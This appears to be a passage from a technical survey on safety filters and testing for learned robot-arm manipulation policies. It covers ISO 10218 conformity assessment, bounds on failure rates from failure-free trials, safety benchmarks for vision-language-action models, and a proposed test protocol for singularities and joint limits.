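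*FAITH* and two related papers extend the case for training a policy together with its safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not limit the performance a policy can reach. Intuitively, a filter that leaves every safe action unchanged also leaves the best safe policy unchanged. A filter with a wide margin doesn't meet this condition because it also blocks safe actions, so the dispute over singularity margins also bears on whether filtering limits performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) does this without a safety term in the reward, but its filter is learned, so the proof for an ideal filter doesn't guarantee the safety of the deployed one.

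Neither of the two controlled comparisons used a robot arm. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning, but only three concerned manipulation, and only two of those included physical experiments. The closest evidence for arms comes from Kiemel and Kröger's simulated humanoid, which reached more targets and needed its fallback less often when the policy was trained with the safety check. Aljalbout and colleagues' rate limiter disrupted learning, which suggests that training with a safety mechanism helps only if the policy can observe what determines the correction to its actions.

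These results come from reinforcement learning, but developers train most large manipulation policies by imitation and add the filter afterwards. A fair test on an arm would compare policies trained on demonstrations recorded through a filter for joint limits and singularities with policies trained on the same tasks recorded without it. Running both groups with and without the filter would separate the filter's direct effect from the policy's adaptation to it. Researchers would need to count corrections, stalls and recoveries as well as successes, and start some trials close to a limit, where ordinary demonstrations give the least guidance.

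## Testing learned policies against industrial requirements

Researchers judge a policy mainly by how often it completes its task. To run the policy in a factory, a company has to show that the whole machine is safe, which requires different evidence. Few published tests provide any of this evidence, and almost none examine singularities or joint limits.

### What a conformity assessment checks

In a conformity assessment, the manufacturer, or sometimes an independent body, establishes that a product meets its applicable requirements. For industrial robots, ISO 10218-1:2025 covers the technical side in clause 6, on verification and validation, and in three annexes. Annex C, on safety functions, and Annex H, on measuring stopping time and distance, are normative, so a manufacturer that claims compliance has to follow them. Annex G is informative, meaning it offers guidance. The consultancy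 Validas describes it as a checklist of about 19 pages that recommends ways to check each risk-reduction measure. For singularities, the annex recommends practical tests or a review of schematics and design material.

These methods suit a conventional controller. An engineer can find the rule that stops the arm near a singularity, then drive the arm there to confirm that it works. A learned policy's parameters contain no such rule that an engineer can read, and good behaviour near one singularity is weak evidence that the policy will behave well near another.

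An assessment also includes a fault analysis. For each safety function, engineers assume a component fault, such as an encoder output stuck at one angle or relay contacts welded together. They work out whether the function would still stop the arm or the system would detect the fault first. They then validate the function on the real robot by triggering it, for example by driving a joint past its monitored limit.

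Stopping time and distance have to be measured because they depend on reaction time, payload and posture. If a monitor takes 20 ms to react, a joint moving at 2.62 rad/s turns 0.05 rad before it starts braking and another 0.34 rad while braking. Integrators use these measurements to position safeguards. If a person could approach at 1.6 m/s and the whole system takes 0.5 s to stop, a light curtain has to be at least 0.8 m from the danger zone, plus an allowance for reaching through it. ISO also lists safety functions that limit stopping time and distance.

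An integrator cannot answer any of these questions from a task success rate. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) tested four policies in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. They measured success, time to success, performance with new objects and positions, and how well the policies followed instructions. Such results help a developer choose a policy, but even a perfect success rate would not justify moving the light curtain closer to the robot.

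### Why a policy can't simply have a performance level

A performance level always belongs to one specified safety function. According to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions, an annex to ISO 10218-2 lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application. Each function has a trigger and a safe response, such as stopping the arm when a joint passes 30°. A task instruction such as "Put the parts in the box" has neither, so there is no defined dangerous failure to count.

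Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers show this mostly by calculation. Suppose a function has two channels, each with one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the system checks both every 8 hours. If the channels fail independently, both will fail within the same 8-hour period less than once in a billion hours. If 2% of failures disable both channels at once, perhaps through overheating, this adds one failure per 5 million hours. These shared failures make up nearly all of the total, but the function still meets the rate for level d.

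The calculation works because hardware components fail at random and mostly independently. A policy's mistakes come from its training, and two identical copies given the same images will tend to make the same mistake, so adding a second channel that runs the same policy gives little protection.

Conventional software also has errors that a second copy would repeat. Validas notes that the robot standard refers to ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 for software. Those standards control such errors during development through written requirements, reviews and tests. An engineer can trace a line of conventional code to a requirement, but not the parameters of a trained network.

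### What failure-free trials can prove

If calculation is unavailable, the alternative is to run the policy and count failures. Suppose it fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n clean trials:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Failure probability still possible |
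|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Many of the real-robot experiments described earlier used ten trials per task. Even 300 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would mean more than one failure an hour for a robot that completes two runs a minute. If one run fails, about 470 trials are needed to reach the same 1% upper bound.

After T hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/T per hour. Showing by operation alone that the rate is below one per million hours would therefore take about three million hours without a failure, which is 342 years of continuous work for one robot, or almost three and a half years for a hundred robots. The count restarts whenever retraining changes the policy.

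The trials also have to be independent. Running 20 start positions 15 times each gives 300 runs, but if the outcome depends mainly on the start position, the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 14% than to 1%.

Ordinary trials may also miss the difficult postures, especially when the objects are well inside the arm's reach, as in the tests by Azimi and colleagues. If a policy comes close to a singularity in one run out of a thousand, there is a 74% chance that 300 runs will include no such approach and therefore provide no evidence about what happens there.

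The probability of a failure near a singularity is the probability that the policy gets there multiplied by the probability that it then fails. Logs from ordinary operation can bound the first probability, and deliberate tests near singularities can bound the second. If the bounds are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the combined bound is 1 in 100,000. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, the combined bound holds with at least 90% confidence. The deliberate tests must approach singularities as the policy does in operation, with similar speeds and directions.

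### RoboGate: looking for the edge of failure

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, uses a similar idea to find the conditions in which a simulated robot starts to fail. The tests vary eight quantities:

- friction;
- the object's mass, size, shape and centre of mass;
- the object's placement;
- the number of obstacles;
- IK noise, an uncertainty of up to 0.04 rad in joint position.

The software ran 10,000 widely spread trials on a Franka Panda, then divided the range of each continuous variable into ten bins and kept the bins with success rates between 30% and 70%. It then ran another 10,000 trials within those bins.

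IK noise is the only directly kinematic variable, though placement also affects the arm's posture. Noise was among the strongest predictors of failure. Kim estimates that success drops to 50% at 0.010 rad of noise, but the 95% interval runs from 0.0004 to 0.020 rad. A scripted controller performed all these trials, so the boundaries describe the task and that controller, not a learned policy. The method would still work with other variables, including the smallest singular value of the Jacobian and the distance to each joint limit.

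The clearest kinematic effect appeared when Kim ran the scripted controller on different arms, with 10,000 trials each and a workspace centred about 0.5 m from the base. The UR5e (0.85 m reach) succeeded in 74.3% of trials, compared with 61.6% for the UR10e (1.30 m) and 9.6% for the UR3e (0.50 m). Kim attributes the UR3e's result to working at the edge of its reach and the UR10e's partly to extreme joint configurations close to its base. The simulator recorded every failure on these three arms as a missed grasp, so we can't tell from the results whether a target was out of reach or the arm stalled near a singularity.

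To pass RoboGate, a policy must succeed in at least 92% of grasps, cause no collisions and drop at most 3% of objects. Its cycle time and missed grasps must also stay close to a baseline. Kim tested seven VLAs on 68 scenarios, and none completed any of them, while the scripted controller completed them all. One of the seven, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark for which Kim had fine-tuned it.

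Kim concludes that benchmark success does not predict readiness for industry. The scripted controller's perfect score shows that the tasks were possible. But that controller presumably didn't depend on the camera images or on how the software scaled the policies' outputs, and a mismatch in either could also have caused the learned policies' failures. The fine-tuned GR00T had no collisions in its 68 runs, which is still consistent with a true collision rate of about 4%. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence of safety because the policy never grasped an object.

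### What safety benchmarks leave out

Some benchmarks check how a policy completes its task as well as whether it does. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored runs from LIBERO and a set of simulated kitchen tasks against eight kinds of constraint, including contact force, movement of nearby objects, joint torque and self-collision. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of the LIBERO tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their runs violated at least one constraint. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs did. Success rates alone miss these violations. A violation is not necessarily dangerous, however, since pushing a nearby object by 5 mm counts as one.

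None of the eight constraints covers joint position, joint speed or singularities. The torque constraint caps every joint at 87 N·m, which is the limit for the Panda's first four joints, but its wrist joints are limited to 12 N·m. Torque is also a poor warning of a singularity, because it can stay moderate there.

Fan and colleagues also calculate hand speed but exclude it from the safety score. They explain that their recordings lack the distance to people, link speeds, payload and stopping distances needed to judge the risk, all of which an industrial assessment has to consider.

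Adding kinematic constraints to this benchmark should be easy. Its software already reads the joint states, and when the team added another constraint as a test, they wrote 87 new lines of text and code and needed no new robot runs. Researchers could score the distance to each joint limit and the smallest singular value in much the same way.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include 500 starting configurations for the arm in *LIBERO-Safety* but don't describe choosing any for closeness to a singularity or joint limit. The benchmark's "kinematic spatial constraints" detect contact between the robot and protected objects, and its other physical constraint limits gripper force. π0.5's collision rate rose from 2.7% to 4.7% when the starting configuration varied. With ten trials per task and three training seeds, the increase amounts to only a few collisions.

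The benchmark's failure analysis describes some policies that avoided a collision by halting or oscillating, but ended in what the paper calls a kinematic deadlock, a restricted configuration from which the arm could not finish the task. The benchmark counts a deadlock as a failed task rather than a safety violation. This is reasonable because a stalled arm usually hurts nobody, but the paper doesn't report how many failures were deadlocks or whether singularities or joint limits caused them.

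### When a joint does not move as commanded

A policy may command a joint that can't move because it is at its limit or because a filter is blocking it. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, created a similar situation on a simulated Franka Panda by locking one joint, restricting it to a narrow range around its current position, or multiplying its friction. They ran 2,000 LIBERO episodes for each condition. The table gives π0.5's success rates with these faults. Its success rate on a healthy arm was 96.6%.

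| Faulty joint, counted from the base | Locked | 5% of normal range | 300 times normal friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4% | 85.5% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 81.6% | 44.0% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| 6 | 86.9% | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 66.7% | 71.4% | 67.7% |

Losing joint 2 or 4 made many tasks nearly impossible for any controller, so those rows are weak evidence about the policy. The friction results are more informative because friction leaves every posture within the arm's range and changes only how the arm responds to commands. Success still fell sharply for several joints.

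Classical IK did not solve the problem. Jo and colleagues gave an IK solver the identity of the locked joint, but π0.5's average success fell slightly, from 48.4% to 46.8%. They explain that the solver corrects each step separately while the overall motion drifts away from what the policy learned. Poor conditioning may also contribute, since removing a joint can lower the Jacobian's smallest singular value but never raise it. The paper doesn't report singular values, so this is a guess.

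The team also locked a joint for part of an episode and then released it. The longer the joint stayed locked, the less often the policy completed the task. A policy may therefore fail to recover from a joint limit even after the arm can move freely again.

A small network raised average success with a locked joint to 55.2% by detecting the fault from recent joint motion and correcting the policy's hand translations. On a real arm with either of two joints locked, π0.5 succeeded in most trials with this correction, after failing every trial without it. The study measured task success but not joint speeds or forces, so it doesn't show whether the failures were dangerous.

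### Why velocity limits still matter

In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) looked for warning signs of failure in the commands of three policies over 450 simulated episodes. Two of the policies pushed a block in two dimensions, and the third controlled a pair of arms with 14 joints.

Gupta rates each warning sign by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher on that sign than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Velocity violations scored between 0.41 and 0.69, while the rate at which commands reversed direction scored between 0.79 and 0.93. Gupta concludes that counting velocity violations is a poor way to predict failure.

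Velocity limits are still useful for safety even if they don't predict failure, because they restrict how much harm a motion can do and how far the arm travels before it stops. Halving a joint's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. A run can also fail at a safe speed. Gupta found that the two-armed policy often failed through actions that were physically valid but wrong for the task.

The "velocity" in this study is the change between successive commands, not the measured speed of a joint. In the block-pushing task, its unit is pixels per step. A check on commands to the robot's hand would therefore miss a spike in joint speed near a singularity.

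Enforcing the limits caused no statistically significant drop in success rate, but the samples were small. The two-armed policy succeeded in 31 of 50 runs without the limits and 28 of 50 with them, which is compatible with anything from a modest gain to a drop of about 25 percentage points.

### A test protocol for singularities and joint limits

No standard or published study prescribes the following protocol. It is a synthesis of the methods and gaps described so far.

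The tester first specifies the complete system, including the policy, controller, filter, tool, payload and update rates, and keeps it unchanged during testing. Software then samples postures across the joint ranges. For each posture, it computes the distance to every joint limit and the smallest singular value σ of a Jacobian with consistent units.

The threshold σ₀ is the highest speed the policy may command divided by the limit on combined joint speed. For limits of 0.1 m/s and 2.5 rad/s, σ₀ is 0.04. The tester uses the map to choose pairs of start poses and targets.

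| Group | Start pose | Target or event |
|---|---|---|
| Control | σ above 2σ₀, every joint at least 0.5 rad from its limits | Ordinary task positions |
| Near a singularity | σ spread evenly between 0 and 2σ₀ | Hand motion along the worst direction, both ways |
| Wrist crossing | Joint 5 at +20° | A pose that requires joint 5 to be negative |
| Joint limit | One joint 0.05 to 0.4 rad from a limit, each limit in turn | A pose that requires the joint to back away |
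| Interruption | As in the three difficult groups | A stop during the motion, followed by a restart |

Most six-axis arms can reach a wrist target with joint 5 either positive or negative, so a policy could avoid taking joint 5 through zero by turning joint 4 half a turn. To force the crossing whatever path the hand takes, the tester has to check every IK solution and keep only targets for which all permitted solutions have joint 5 negative. The tester may need to narrow joint 4's range in software to rule out the positive solutions.

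Testers should first run each pair with a scripted joint-space motion and remove any that the arm can't complete. The policy then runs in simulation with the real controller's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. After that, it runs on the real arm behind a closed fence, first at reduced speed and then at production speed.

For each run, the tester records:

- the peak measured speed of every joint, and of the elbow as a point in space;
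- the smallest σ and the smallest distance to each joint limit;
- every stop, its cause and the distance travelled before standstill;
- the largest difference between the commanded and measured hand pose;
- the length of every stall, defined for example as hand motion below 10% of the commanded speed;
- whether the arm resumes the task within 10 seconds without an operator.

The recordings should run at the controller's full rate. At 15 samples per second, a joint moving at 2.62 rad/s turns 10° between samples, so the log could miss a short speed spike.

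If a group has 300 different pairs and no run exceeds a chosen joint speed, the tester can put an upper bound of 1% on the probability of exceeding that speed in that group. Pooling the five groups would lower the bound to 0.2%, but only for that artificial mix of tests, so the results should stay separate. An integrator can use them to estimate how often the robot will stop in production and to decide which postures to exclude, but not to justify removing a safeguard that protects people.

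Once developers know the test pairs, they will be tempted to train on them, so the tester should draw new pairs from the same map for each policy release.
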